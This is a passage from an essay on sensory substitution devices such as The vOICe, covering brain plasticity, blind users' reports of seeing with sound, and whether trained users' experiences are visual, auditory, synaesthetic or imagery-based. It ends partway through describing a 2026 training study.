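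A person's history alone does not determine whether the experience is visual or tactile, though. One of the people who felt the tingle on the tongue had gone blind late, and most of Ortiz's late-blind participants only ever felt the pins. The studies also differ in other ways, including the part of the body, the length of training and whether the signal came from the skin or from a magnetic pulse. It would help to stimulate the visual cortex of people like Ortiz's seven after training, to find out whether a pulse makes them see a line while it makes other trained participants feel one on the palm.

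Some researchers think that people can have visual experiences without ever having seen. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* (Ilic, Bertani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 studies and found several reports of visual dreams in people blind from birth. Some of these people drew their dreams almost as accurately as sighted people did. But a drawing records location and shape, which a blind person can learn by touch, so it cannot show that the dream was like seeing.

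These results count against the view that the visual cortex is a medium with a fixed character. Activity there can accompany seeing lights in one person and feeling the tongue tingle in another, so a researcher who knows only that the area is active cannot tell which the person is experiencing. Deroy and Auvray draw the same conclusion and warn against assuming that a device gives its users visual experience just because it activates their visual cortex.

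The results are compatible with the view that the character of an experience depends on the brain. It could depend on a larger pattern of activity, which might include the touch areas in a person who feels tingling on the tongue but not in a person who sees a line. Block, who expects mental paint to turn out to be something in the brain, could accept all of these findings. Hurley and Noë could too, although their explanation relies on learned links with movement and so fits poorly with Ortiz's results, since the participants kept their hands still.

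### Sorted by task or by sense?

The name "visual cortex" may be misleading. Kupers and his co-authors argue in their review that many of its areas are *supramodal*, meaning that each does a particular job, such as recognising shapes or following motion, whichever sense provides the information. In sighted people the information usually comes from the eyes, so these areas seem to be for vision.

In one experiment they describe, sighted people looked at plastic bottles, shoes and casts of faces and, at another time, felt them without looking. Each kind of object produced its own pattern of activity in an area on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise things by sight. For bottles and shoes, the pattern from touch resembled the pattern from vision. People blind from birth also had distinct patterns for different objects, so this organisation had developed in them without sight.

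The area for visual motion provides further support, because it responded when raised dots slid under people's fingertips, both in sighted people and in people who had never seen. Only the front part responded in sighted people, while the rear part did too in blind people. Stimulating the front part in sighted people made them worse at noticing changes in the speed of something moving under their fingers. The response in blind people contradicts the 2006 study of the doll's face, which found no response to motion across the skin in people blind from birth.

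Results with the tongue display follow the same pattern. According to *Neural Pathways Conveying Novisual Information to the Visual Cortex*, blind people who use it to recognise shapes activate areas that sighted people use to do so by eye. Judging motion activates the motion area, and recognising a route activates a different area, towards the side and underside of the brain. Reading may follow this pattern even in people who can see. Siuda-Krzywicka, Bola and colleagues (2016), in *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, taught sighted adults to read Braille by touch. An area that normally responds to printed words became more active when they read Braille, and they read less accurately when the researchers disrupted it with TMS.

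This account would explain why activity in the visual cortex is a poor guide to what an experience is like. The activity would indicate what a person is perceiving, such as a shape or a movement, but not which sense she is using. That fits representationalism, because an area that responds to motion from either sense seems to track content. But a sighted person who feels dots slide under her fingertips does not normally think she is seeing them, although her motion area is active. Something else must make the experience tactile. A representationalist would point to the texture and pressure she also feels, while a defender of mental paint would point to a felt quality of touch itself.

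Language is harder for the account to explain. Amedi, Floel and colleagues (2004), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the occipital pole interferes with verbal processing*, found that disrupting the rearmost part of the visual cortex made it harder for blind people to come up with suitable verbs. In sighted people, this area does not use information from the eyes to come up with verbs. In blind people, it therefore seems to have taken on a new job rather than continuing its old one with a new source of information. *Spatial and Temporal Perception in Sensory Deprivation* treats these as separate possibilities, and both may occur in different parts of the same brain.

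Animal experiments also suggest that what a brain area does can depend on its input. In newborn hamsters, surgeons redirected nerves from the eyes to the pathway for hearing. Cells in the hearing area then responded to lines in particular directions, as cells in the visual cortex normally do. The animals learned to tell visual patterns apart as well as ordinary hamsters, and lost the ability when the hearing area was damaged. If the area's function were fixed, it should not have been able to do this. However, we can't tell from these results whether the patterns looked like anything to the hamsters.

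Newer evidence is just as divided. The 2023 editorial *Brain plasticity following sensory loss* summarises an analysis of many studies in which blind people found their way by touch or sound. In most of them, people blind from birth used the same brain pathways as sighted people. It also describes an experiment on a brain area that responds to the sight of bodies and, in sighted people, helps with their own actions. In people blind from birth, the area's role in action had not developed, and its connections with the areas for movement and touch were weaker. This role seems to depend on having watched one's own body move.

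## Late blind users who say they see with sound

Ortiz's participants saw plain lines of light, but two women who could see earlier in life and have used The vOICe for years describe whole scenes, including a sink with depth in it and a tree beside a cracked pavement. The psychologist Jamie Ward and Peter Meijer, the physicist who invented the device, recorded the women's experiences in *Visual experiences in the blind induced by an auditory sensory substitution device* (2010).

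If the women now see by means of sound, their experience is no longer auditory, even though it comes through their ears. But they may instead hear the sounds as they always did and also picture the scene. Knowing what the sounds contain helps us judge which is more likely.

### How The vOICe turns a picture into sound

According to The vOICe's website, the software divides each picture into 64 rows and 64 columns and reduces it to 16 levels of grey. It plays the columns from left to right in about a second, and a click marks the start of the next picture. Each row has its own pitch, with the highest at the top, and brighter pixels are louder. The listener hears all the pixels in a column at once, like a chord. Through stereo headphones, the sound also moves from the left ear to the right as the columns play.

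Take a thin white line on a black background, running from the bottom left corner to the top right. It crosses one pixel in each column, so the listener hears one tone at a time. Suppose the tones run from 500 to 5,000 Hz and each is higher than the one below it by the same ratio. Numbering the rows from 1 at the bottom to 64 at the top, the frequency of row i is:

f(i) = 500 × 10^((i − 1)/63) Hz.

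Each row's frequency is therefore about 3.7 per cent higher than that of the row below, a little more than half a semitone. If the scan takes 1.05 seconds, each column lasts about 16 milliseconds.

| Column | Row of the white pixel | Time from the start | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 s | 500 Hz |
| 22 | 22 | 0.34 s | 1,077 Hz |
| 43 | 43 | 0.69 s | 2,321 Hz |
| 64 | 64 | 1.03 s | 5,000 Hz |

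The columns in the table are equally far apart, and each frequency is about 2.15 times the one before. People judge pitch by ratios, so they hear the line as a tone that rises at a steady rate. If the rows were equally spaced in hertz instead, each step would be about 71 Hz. That is more than two semitones at the bottom of the picture but only a quarter of a semitone at the top, so a straight line would seem to rise quickly and then level off.

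Using equal ratios blurs the bottom of the picture, because the lowest tones are less than 20 Hz apart and 16 milliseconds is too short to separate tones that close.

A horizontal line produces a steady tone, and a vertical line produces a brief burst of every pitch at once. The sounds don't represent colour. The picture is flat, so any impression of depth has to come from perspective or from how the sounds change as the user moves. The device can't convey smooth motion because it presents only one picture a second.

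### Pat Fletcher and Claire Cheskin

The journalist Bijal Trivedi, who wrote about both women in *New Scientist* in 2010, reports that Pat Fletcher lost her sight at 21. She kept a pinpoint of vision in her left eye and could sometimes see red or green through it. She started using The vOICe nearly twenty years later. At first she put objects on a scanner and compared the sound of each one with how it felt in her hand. In a 2002 conference abstract on The vOICe's website, she likens this stage to studying a photograph "using only your fingertips" and says she often nearly gave up. Her breakthrough came when she mounted a webcam on a cap, walked around with it, and saw the blinds at a window down her hallway.

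Another page of the website, *Artificial Synesthesia for Synthetic Vision*, reproduces messages that Fletcher wrote over the next few years. In November 2000, after several months of daily use, she turned back to her kitchen sink and saw depth in it. It reminded her of looking down a well as a child. She stepped away and came back to check, and the depth was still there. She had begun to sense the depth of rooms too, though only when she stood still, with "my mind filling in the rest of the picture".

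In August 2002 she insisted that the device gave her a perception of light. Without it, she saw a grey fog through the slit in her left eye, but with it she saw clear whites that shaded down to black, like a black-and-white television programme. By October 2003 the soundscapes had become "background" noise, leaving "true and working black and white vision".

Colour came later, according to Mirko Farina's account of the study in *Neither Touch nor Vision*. Fletcher wrote in 2008 that she had expected her mood or surroundings to change the images, colours and "motion effects", but they did not. But in 2010 she told Trivedi that what she saw was like an old black-and-white film, with depth and texture. She may have seen colours only with some sounds or objects.

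Trivedi says Claire Cheskin still had enough eyesight to make out large objects close to her and the outlines of people, but not their expressions. Cheskin compared her experience to having two computer monitors on at once. One showed "a very grey blurred version of the real world", which was presumably what she saw with her eyes. The other showed a light grey arc on a plain grey background. Sometimes she switched her attention between them.

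Both women said they also saw things in response to sounds when they were not wearing the device. Cheskin told Trivedi that her cockatiel's shrieks produced a spiky shape and that the warning beeps of a reversing lorry produced little rectangles. Only loud noises produced shapes, and she seemed to see each shape before she heard the sound.

The rectangles are what we would expect from The vOICe's code, which turns a short horizontal bar into a sound that, like a beep, starts and stops sharply and stays at one pitch. The spikes are weaker evidence of the code's influence, because people who have never used the device also tend to associate harsh sounds with jagged shapes.

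There are reasons to be cautious about these reports. Farina mentions that both women had worked with Meijer for a long time. Cheskin described her experience in the terms of a theory, calling it "artificially induced synaesthesia". Fletcher's message of October 2003 was an enthusiastic reply to a news article in which Meijer said that the brain is interested in the content of information, not in what carries it. Meijer also published a selection of blind users' comments on The vOICe's website, warning that they do not represent all users and that some people might dislike the device and give it up.

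A 2009 experiment gives the reports some support. Trivedi reports that researchers used repeated magnetic pulses to disrupt an area of Fletcher's visual cortex that processes shape. She said the world got darker, "like someone slowly turning down the lights", and afterwards she couldn't make sense of the soundscapes. This suggests that the area contributes to her experience, so "seeing" is probably more than her way of talking about skilled listening. It doesn't establish what kind of visual experience she has, since the visual cortex could contribute to synaesthesia, imagery or sight.

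### Synaesthesia

A person with synaesthesia may hear the word "Monday" and also see red. *Seeing sounds and tingling tongues* gives this example and suggests that sensory substitution might create a "synthetic" form of the condition. Others have since supported this idea. *Designing sensory-substitution devices* summarises the argument of Ward and his colleague Wright, who think that using a device might count as acquired synaesthesia once the user experiences objects as outside the body.

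On this account, Fletcher hears the soundscape, and the sound also triggers a visual experience. Cheskin's rectangles fit the account best, because the lorry's beeps didn't encode a picture.

Farina adds that the result is a partly new sense, which could combine hearing or touch with sight without matching any of the three. He agrees with Block and Prinz that experience with a device is not simply visual, but thinks they were wrong to conclude that it must be tactile or auditory. He relies on the two women and on a small study in which sighted learners compared the experience to different senses depending on the task.

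Farina admits that people might instead be switching between hearing and something like vision. He argues that even then we can treat the final experience as a blend, but this doesn't follow. Someone who looks back and forth between a score and an orchestra has two kinds of experience in turn, and neither becomes a blend. Synaesthesia doesn't normally create a new quality either. The red that some synaesthetes experience with the word "Monday" is an ordinary visual quality with an unusual cause. If Fletcher is a synaesthete, that suggests she has regained a kind of experience she used to have rather than gained a new one.

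To support the comparison, Farina uses a list of features from the neuroscientists Richard Cytowic and David Eagleman, who describe synaesthesia as involuntary, memorable, emotional, consistent and spatially extended. Farina finds all of these in experienced device users except emotion, which he says some synaesthetes lack too. His argument about memory is weak, however. He says the experiences are memorable because users learn the device's code so thoroughly that they apply it without the device, but remembering a code is different from finding the experiences it produces memorable.

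Farina also points out that some researchers explain synaesthesia by the unmasking of existing connections, which is how Kupers and colleagues explain the brain activity of device users. But these connections might also allow a sound to prompt a mental image, so synaesthesia and the users' experience could share a mechanism and still be different. Farina accepts that two users are weak evidence for his view.

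In *Mixing up the Senses*, Kirsch, Job and Auvray (2020) conclude that sensory substitution is not a form of artificially induced synaesthesia. There are several reasons to agree with them about what people experience while using the device.

The red that a synaesthete sees on hearing "Monday" carries no information about Monday, and another synaesthete may see green. Fletcher's images, by contrast, correspond to what is in front of the camera, and two people who learn the same code should see roughly the same shapes. The code also undermines the argument from consistency. Meijer designed it so that a rising tone always stands for a rising line, so practised users would interpret the tone consistently whether or not they were synaesthetes.

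Synaesthetic experiences also usually lack what *Neurophenomenology of Induced and Natural Synaesthesia* (2019) calls "perceptual presence". Synaesthetes do not normally take the extra colour to be a real feature of their surroundings. Fletcher, however, took the depth she saw to be the depth of the sink, and walked up to the sink again to make sure.

Neither point applies to the rectangles that Cheskin sees when she hears a lorry. There are no rectangles in the street, and nothing suggests that she thinks there are. The synaesthesia account may therefore be right about ordinary sounds but wrong about soundscapes.

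Even when ordinary sounds produce visual experiences, the device may not be the only cause. The same review describes nine patients who lost sight through damage to the optic nerve and, within one to three days, began to see flashes or patterns in response to sounds. In another study, sounds produced flashes or patterns in 57 per cent of sighted participants after five minutes without visual input. But the same sound gave the nine patients different experiences at different times, whereas Cheskin's rectangles follow the code she had learned. It would help to know whether she or Fletcher saw anything in response to loud noises before they started using The vOICe.

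### Imagery guided by sound

Many people who hear the words "a white parked car" picture one, though only vaguely. The vOICe's website uses this example to explain what the device might do. A soundscape would work like a very precise description, from which users would know what to picture and where. Meijer writes on the site that soundscapes "scaffold mental imagery".

Ward and Meijer think the women's visual experience probably depends on what they remember about shapes and perspective from when they could see, as well as on visualising the sound as it arrives.

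This would explain why the women report more than the sounds contain. Fletcher saw colours, though the code has only shades of grey. The depth in her sink reminded her of a well she had looked into as a child, and she already knew from touch how her rooms were arranged. Guarniero, who had never seen, reported objects in a space without depth. He used a different device and had less practice, so the comparison is only suggestive, but his report is what we would expect if the depth the women describe came partly from visual memory.

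The cracked pavement is another example. If a picture showed a whole six-metre tree, each of the picture's 64 rows would cover more than nine centimetres, and a narrow crack would hardly affect the sound. Fletcher may have used a version with more pixels or pointed the camera down at the pavement first. But if she saw the tree and the crack together, as she told Trivedi, memory probably supplied some of the scene.

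The women's experiences could be imagery even though they did not choose to see anything. People usually picture things on purpose, but imagery can be involuntary, as when a smell brings back a childhood kitchen. Imagery is also not always easy to distinguish from synaesthesia. Farina cites research that divides synaesthetes into those who see their colours out in the world and those who see them "in the mind's eye". For the second group, the two explanations differ mainly in whether the link between sound and image depends on what the person knows about the scene.

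An experimenter could test for this by showing Fletcher altered versions of familiar things, such as a mug without a handle. If she saw a handle anyway, her knowledge of mugs must have supplied it. If she saw the mug as it was, and could also draw unfamiliar objects accurately, the imagery explanation would hold only if the sound controlled her images so closely that they would be hard to distinguish from perception.

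### Has hearing become seeing?

Fletcher herself says that she sees. In her 2002 abstract she called the experience "vision, but with limitations", because she missed fine detail and struggled in unfamiliar places.

Fletcher's best evidence that she sees with sound is that the sounds receded while the scene remained, whereas someone following a spoken description normally keeps hearing the words. She also came to depend on the soundscapes. When she did her housework wearing headphones that played music instead, she stumbled into walls and said it was like being blinded again. But the headphones would also have masked the everyday sounds that help blind people get around, and losing any familiar source of information might make someone clumsy.

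Meijer conjectured at the same conference that whether something counts as vision or hearing depends more on the information content than on the physical carrier. He acknowledged that even if blind users behaved like sighted people and had activity in their visual cortex, a sceptic could still say the brain was "only" processing sound in a very sophisticated way. He therefore thought researchers might have to collect reports from many users and analyse them statistically.

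O'Regan's theory also allows for seeing through the ears, but he told Trivedi that The vOICe lacks the immediacy of vision because it takes time to scan each picture. A sighted person who glances at a diagonal line sees both ends at once, while a user of the device hears them a second apart. If Fletcher experiences the whole line together, her brain has to retain the first part until the rest arrives. This could still be perception, since we also hear a melody over time, but it makes it harder to tell how much memory contributes and how much the sound does.

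Colour and the lorry are the hardest cases for the perceptual account to explain. It would have to treat both as mistakes by a usually reliable system, much like the illusions of ordinary vision. On present evidence, imagery guided by sound seems the best explanation of what the women experience with the device, perhaps combined with acquired synaesthesia for ordinary noises. The fading of the sounds is the main reason not to rule out the perceptual account.

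### Adding a quality and replacing one

Suppose Fletcher hears a rising tone and also sees or pictures a rising white line. Both the synaesthesia and the imagery explanations imply that the quality of hearing remains and a second quality is added. This poses no threat to representationalism, because the two experiences differ in content as well as in character. One is of a sound with a certain pitch and loudness, and the other is of a line with a certain slope and brightness.

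The two experiences might still share some content. A skilled listener may hear the tone *as* a line that slopes upwards, with the same slope as the pictured line. If hearing the slope is still a different experience from picturing it, Lopes's objection to Dretske applies again, with the advantage that one person can compare the two experiences at the same moment.

Representationalists could answer, as Dretske did about sight and touch, that other properties account for the difference. For instance, the pictured line is bright and the tone is not. Noordhof's argument in *Sensory Substitution and the Challenge from Acclimatisation* weakens this answer. On some theories, what an experience represents depends on its links with things in the world. On these theories, a trained user's hearing might represent brightness too, because the loudness of a soundscape depends on the brightness of the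 scene. Representationalists could still point to pitch and timing, which only the heard line has. Their critics would also first have to show that users hear the slope rather than work it out from the pitch.

If Fletcher's hearing had instead become sight, a visual quality would have replaced the auditory one. That would refute the dominance view in her case, but representationalists could accept it, because what her experience represents would also have changed. She noticed strange noises at first and a sink later. Her case would refute representationalism only if she had heard the sink as a deep bowl in the early months and then begun to see it as one, with nothing else about the content changing. In her messages, she describes beginning to perceive depth and to have visual experiences at the same time.

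### People blind from birth

The evidence from Fletcher and Cheskin can't show what The vOICe is like for someone who has never seen. *Designing sensory-substitution devices* points out that the brain areas they use with it had probably already served vision. Both also had some remaining sight and memories of light, perspective and colour to draw on. They aren't typical of people who lose their sight later, either. Only one of the seven people in Ortiz's study who went blind at 16 or older saw lines.

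People blind from birth can learn to use The vOICe. Ella Striem-Amit and two colleagues tested nine of them in *'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*. As Meijer (2014) reports in *The vOICe*, their acuity scores ranged from 20/200 to 20/600, and five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. Someone with a score of 20/400 can make out at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can make out at 400. These scores measure how much detail people could extract from the sounds, not whether they saw anything.

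If Fletcher's experience consists of imagery built from visual memories, users without such memories should not have an experience like hers. If following the laws of sight is enough for seeing, as O'Regan thinks, they should come to see with enough practice. The synaesthesia account makes no clear prediction, because it leaves open whether a visual cortex that has never received signals from the eyes can produce a visual quality. The people who felt their tongues tingle when researchers stimulated that area are a reason to doubt that it can.

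People blind from birth could say whether the soundscapes faded after years of use, as Fletcher's did, and whether any experience unlike hearing replaced them, even if their reports of light would be hard to interpret.

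## Sighted learners after three hours of training

Pat Fletcher and Claire Cheskin had used The vOICe for years when Ward and Meijer interviewed them, so Ward and Meijer could not test them before they learned it. Sighted volunteers can take the same tests before and after training, and experimenters can compare them with people who get no training. Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray did this with 32 sighted adults in *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device* (2021).

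### A line that gets in the way

The experiment adapts the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word. They take longer to say "blue" when blue letters spell "red", because they can't help reading the word. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues expected that if trained listeners automatically turn a soundscape into an image of a line, seeing a different line at the same moment should make the sound harder to identify.

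Participants learned to press a different key for each of four soundscapes, which were made from white lines with different slopes, two rising and two falling. In the main task, a sound played for one second while a line appeared on a screen. Participants had to identify the sound and ignore the line, which matched the sound in a quarter of the trials. In a separate block, they heard the sounds with no line.

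Half the participants then trained with The vOICe for three hours over two days and repeated the task. The control group repeated it after a similar interval without training.

| Group and session | Correct with a matching line | Correct with a different line |
|---|---|---|
| Trained group, before training | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Trained group, after training | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Control group, first session | 80.1% | 79.2% |
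| Control group, second session | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The article also gives a second, lower set of figures for the control group, but in both sets the figures for the two kinds of line differ by less than one percentage point.

Before training, it made no difference whether the line matched the sound. After training, a line that didn't match the sound roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. A matching line did not measurably help, but trained people were already right 92.0 per cent of the time with no line, so the experiment could hardly have detected any improvement.

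Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Participants' mistakes depended on which sound had played, not which line had appeared, so they were not just answering according to the line they saw. The effect also did not come from the natural tendency to associate rising pitch with upward movement. People responded faster when the sound and the line both rose or both fell, but they also did so before training, and this match did not affect their accuracy.

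It is less certain that the training caused the interference. A significant effect in one group and none in the other is not enough to show this, because the change also has to be reliably larger in the trained group. Let D be accuracy with matching lines minus accuracy with different lines. In the trained group, D rose from −0.6 to 5.2 percentage points, while in the control group it fell from 0.9 to 0. The difference between these changes is:

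(5.2 + 0.6) − (0 − 0.9) = 6.7 percentage points.

The corresponding statistical test, a three-way interaction between group, session and type of line, gave p = 0.07. If training had no effect on interference, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers conventionally require less than 5 per cent.

Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues point out that they expected interference in only one of the four rows of the table, and that both groups improved so much with repetition that a smaller effect would be hard to detect. This may explain why the test fell short, but getting the missing evidence would take a larger study. It would also help to give the control group three hours of practice with the same sounds and no pictures, because only the trained group had spent that time thinking about sounds and slopes.

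Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that trained listeners see or picture lines. In the original Stroop task, the word "red" interferes with naming a colour even though the word doesn't look red, because people automatically process its meaning, which conflicts with the answer they have to give. A trained listener might similarly recognise a sound as "steep and rising" while recognising the line on the screen as "shallow and falling". Participants matched soundscapes to pictures in part of the training, which encouraged such links. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues leave open whether the interference arises in vision or in a representation that several senses share, and whether it is perceptual or cognitive.

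### Ratings that were visual from the start

The trained group also rated how much the experience resembled hearing, vision and several other senses, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The options included sonar, which bats use to locate things by echoes, because people in an earlier study had often made that comparison themselves. Where the table gives two figures, they are for the first and second days of training.

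| Task just completed | Auditory | Visual | Sonar-like | What participants could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference task, before training | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 | Lines on a screen |
| Recognising shapes | 4.8, 4.9 | 4.1, 4.3 | 3.4, 3.1 | Pictures on a screen |
| Pointing to a black circle | 4.8, 4.7 | 2.6, 2.8 | 3.9, 4.1 | Nothing (blindfolded) |
| Judging the slope of a line | 4.8, 4.9 | 2.6, 2.9 | 3.4, 2.9 | Nothing (blindfolded) |
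| Interference task, after training | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 | Lines on a screen |

The visual rating was already 3.4 before the training began. By then, participants had only learned which key went with which sound, so they can hardly have been seeing with The vOICe. But they had just spent several minutes looking at lines, and some probably included those lines in their answer or took the question to be about the whole task.

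The ratings during training support the same conclusion. They were high when there were pictures on the screen and lower than the starting value when participants wore blindfolds. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues instead suggest that recognising an object depends on its shape, which makes the experience more visual, while locating it depends on distance, which makes it more like sonar. The blindfold explains the ratings better, because the slope of a line has more to do with shape than with distance, yet that task received visual ratings as low as the pointing task did.

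An earlier study, described by Deroy and Auvray, gives another reason for doubt. Blindfolded sighted people who used The vOICe gave varied answers, and one found the experience visual when locating an object but auditory when recognising its shape. Deroy and Auvray report that this pattern was the more common one in that study, the reverse of the 2021 result. They also warn that asking the question may lead participants to guess what the experimenter expects.

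The researchers also tested how well participants could distinguish pitch, loudness and duration, and how well they understood speech in noise. Those who did better on these hearing tests also did better in training, with a correlation of 0.70. The half with the better hearing scores gave recognition a higher visual rating than localisation (4.8 against 2.9) and a lower sonar rating (2.7 against 4.0). In the other half, the ratings did not differ significantly between tasks. However, each half had only eight people, and the researchers analysed the halves separately, so these results do not establish that the two halves differed from each other.

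The fairest comparison is between the two sessions of the interference task, because participants did the same thing and saw the same lines in both. The visual rating rose from 3.4 to 3.9. The article reports no statistical test of this increase and no ratings from the control group, whose ratings might also have risen. Auvray (2025), in *Sensory Substitution*, cites the experiment as evidence that the experience partly resembles vision. The ratings are too weak to support that, because people gave much the same answer before they had learned to use the device.

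The auditory ratings, which are easier to interpret, stayed close to the maximum throughout, so the sounds did not fade into the background for these learners as they eventually did for Fletcher. Any visual experience the learners may have gained in three hours did not replace hearing.

### Using a device as a kind of reading

The Stroop task works because fluent readers can't help reading. Auvray and Ophelia Deroy had already proposed that learning to use a sensory substitution device is much like learning to read.

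Deroy and Auvray argue that researchers have assumed that using a device is a way of perceiving, and have debated only which sense it belongs to. They call this the *perceptual assumption*, and say it has led researchers to emphasise the results that fit it and to treat the others as problems that better technology will solve. For instance, there was no evidence that users could keep track of several objects at once, as sighted people can. Users also draw on what they already know. People trained with The vOICe identify a new object, such as a plant, faster if they practised with objects of the same category.

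Another model for learning The vOICe is learning to read. A child learning to read usually understands spoken words already, and she learns to recognize the same words by sight. Similarly, people learning The vOICe already know about shapes and objects from touch or sight, and they learn to access this knowledge through sound. Deroy and Auvray call this *vertical integration* because the new skill builds on the existing senses rather than adding another one.

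The model makes testable predictions. Readers often fail to notice when "judge" is misspelled as "jugde", so practised users should miss a small error in the soundscape of a familiar object. Beginners go back to reading letter by letter when they meet a long word, so users might go back to working out an unfamiliar object one feature at a time. But these predictions are about mistakes, and could come true whatever the experience was like.

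Deroy and Auvray say that the experience differs from that of both the substituting and the substituted sense but can at times resemble either. Almost any set of ratings would fit this claim, but the comparison with reading suggests something more definite. To a fluent reader, a printed word still looks like black marks on a page, though she rarely notices the shapes of the letters and may also hear the word in her head. If using The vOICe is similar, a soundscape should keep its auditory character, with recognition and perhaps imagery added. This prediction is close to the dominance view, at least for the sound itself.

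The philosopher Jennifer Corns, in *Disambiguating the Perceptual Assumption*, objects that the assumption combines three claims that require different evidence: that using a device is best understood as using a familiar sense such as sight, that it is a new sense, and that it is some kind of perceptual process. The objection is good because most of the limits that Deroy and Auvray describe count only against the first claim. Poor resolution makes using a device unlike normal sight, but a new sense could have poor resolution too. Relying on background knowledge does not rule out perception either, since a radiologist uses her training to see a tumour in a scan.

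The psychologist Michael Proulx (2016) suggests that research on sensory substitution devices might show that perception and cognition are continuous, with no sharp line between them. In that case, using a device could be partly like reading and partly like seeing, and practice might shift the balance.

### Spatial experience that belongs to no sense

Martin and Le Corre accept that practised users experience objects at a distance, but they deny that the experience is visual, tactile or auditory. On their metamodal spatial view, the device stimulates the skin or the ears, and after training this stimulation causes a purely spatial experience.

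They first argue that it is not visual. People normally perceive shape and distance together only by sight, but bats can perceive size and distance together by sonar, so such combinations are not essentially visual. Perceiving that one thing partly hides another is not essentially visual either. If a user sweeps a camera along a stick whose middle is behind a glass, she feels one pattern, then a different one, then the first again, and can take the stick to be a single object that continues behind the glass.

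Martin and Le Corre also discuss an illusion of length that Laurent Renier and colleagues produced with sound. Blindfolded sighted people experienced it, but people blind from an early age did not. Renier's team thought the sighted people were picturing the lines, and took this as evidence that perception with the device is visual. Martin and Le Corre reply that "visualization is not vision", and that ordinary viewers experience the illusion without having to picture anything. People can also experience such illusions by touch, including those blind from an early age. Martin and Le Corre suggest that Renier's early blind participants were unfamiliar with flat pictures that represent depth. Some of these participants said the figure reminded them of a trestle holding up a table.

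This reply also applies to the interference experiment. Even if trained listeners picture a line when they hear its soundscape, it would not follow that they see with their ears.

Martin and Le Corre's case against the dominance view starts from reports that users stop noticing the stimulation on their skin. They respond to Prinz's comparison with a cane by arguing that a cane touches the hand, so the brain can treat it as part of the body, whereas nothing seems to connect a user to a cup across the room. They therefore find it implausible that the user has a tactile sensation at the cup, though they do not rule it out.

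Martin and Le Corre also say that when you see and hear your phone at the same distance, the experience of distance is the same. Block claimed the opposite about seeing and hearing something overhead. They admit that it is hard to separate the experience of distance from the accompanying visual and auditory qualities, so their example is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Block.

In the comments on the *Symposium on Martin & Le Corre, "Sensory Substitution Is Substitution"*, Assaf Weksler argues that if hearing encodes information in a different format from sight and touch, it is unclear how the brain area that processes shape from those two senses could use a soundscape. Users might learn to translate soundscapes by association, but that would not show that the area belongs to no particular sense. Someone who has learned to associate a bell with chocolate may want chocolate when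 it rings, but the brain's system for taste has not started to process sound. Martin and Le Corre reply that all the senses these devices use can share a spatial format, though they do not claim to know how the brain achieves this. Weksler's suggestion remains possible, and learned association could also explain the interference experiment.

Another commenter, Eric Thomson, builds devices that send infrared signals directly to the touch area of rats' brains. He points out that the deference view has trouble with such cases, since there is no existing sense of infrared for the experience to resemble. Martin and Le Corre agree, and say they expect the rats to have spatial experiences with tactile sensations in the background. This makes their view harder to distinguish from the dominance view, because Block could describe the same rats as having tactile experiences that they use to locate things.

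It is also hard to say what a purely spatial experience of a square would be like. Without colour, brightness or pressure, something else must distinguish the inside of the square from the outside. Guarniero's description of objects in a flat space is perhaps the best evidence that such experiences exist, but he said only that he became less aware of the pins.

If Martin and Le Corre are right, representationalists could say that seeing a square and perceiving it with a device have the same spatial character, and that sight only adds colour and brightness. The experience of shape would have no residual quality. Deroy and Auvray's account allows for one, because the experience may keep something of the substituting sense. The 2021 experiment does not favour either account, because the interference could come from a shared spatial representation, from a new route built on hearing and sight,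 or from two conflicting descriptions. The high auditory ratings do not refute Martin and Le Corre either, because their account is about people who have practised long enough to stop noticing the stimulation.

### Changing the code and changing the teaching

If using a device is like reading, people may find some codes easier to learn than others. Deroy and Auvray predicted that, without explicit teaching, people would learn a code more easily if it followed a single natural association, such as the one between high pitch and brightness. They were less sure about The vOICe, which combines several such associations.

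*Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image to sound* (Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues, 2025) compared The vOICe's standard code with one that swapped its axes, so that pitch stood for horizontal position and time ran from top to bottom. In the reversed code, a horizontal line is a short burst of many pitches instead of a long, steady tone. A third group learned an arbitrary tone for each shape. Each group had 20 sighted people, who spent less than half an hour learning roughly half of a set of 39 simple shapes.

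During learning, people chose the right image at the first attempt 90 per cent of the time with the standard code, 84 per cent with the reversed code and 72 per cent with arbitrary tones. In a later test, they chose among five images for both familiar and new shapes. The standard group scored 8.8 percentage points higher than the reversed group, but the difference was not significant. Both did much better than the arbitrary-tone group. On new shapes, only the two groups with a systematic code scored above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that they had learned something about the rule and not just memorised pairs of sounds and images. But average accuracy on new shapes was only 30 per cent across the three groups, and people who could tell that a sound was new could have raised their chances to 33 per cent by ruling out the familiar images.

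A systematic code therefore seems to help, though the single tones were also harder to tell apart. Which axis pitch represents matters less, at least for simple shapes. The two codes may still differ in difficulty, because a real difference of several points could go undetected with 20 people in each group. Kucinkas and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which swapping the axes made soundscapes harder for untrained people to interpret.

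Two such codes could help test the middle position. If that position is right, the horizontal line should seem the same through the long tone and the short burst, apart from the difference between the sounds, to someone who learned both codes well enough to experience the line itself. Nobody in this study could make the comparison, because each person learned only one code.

When asked whether they could draw what they had heard, 65 per cent of the standard group and 79 per cent of the reversed group said yes, compared with 29 per cent of those who learned arbitrary tones. Everyone had been told to picture each image before seeing it, so these answers do not show that soundscapes produce imagery by themselves. When participants described their strategies, 12 mentioned mental imagery and 19 said they had used pitch to work out positions. Both strategies appeared in all three groups, so people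 who learn the same code can use it in different ways.

*Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Moon, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of teaching the same code. Over two weeks, 63 blindfolded sighted adults learned to recognise 23 simple shapes by sound. One group started with eight shapes and added the others in stages, with regular reviews and exercises in comparing similar shapes. The other group practised all 23 from the first session.

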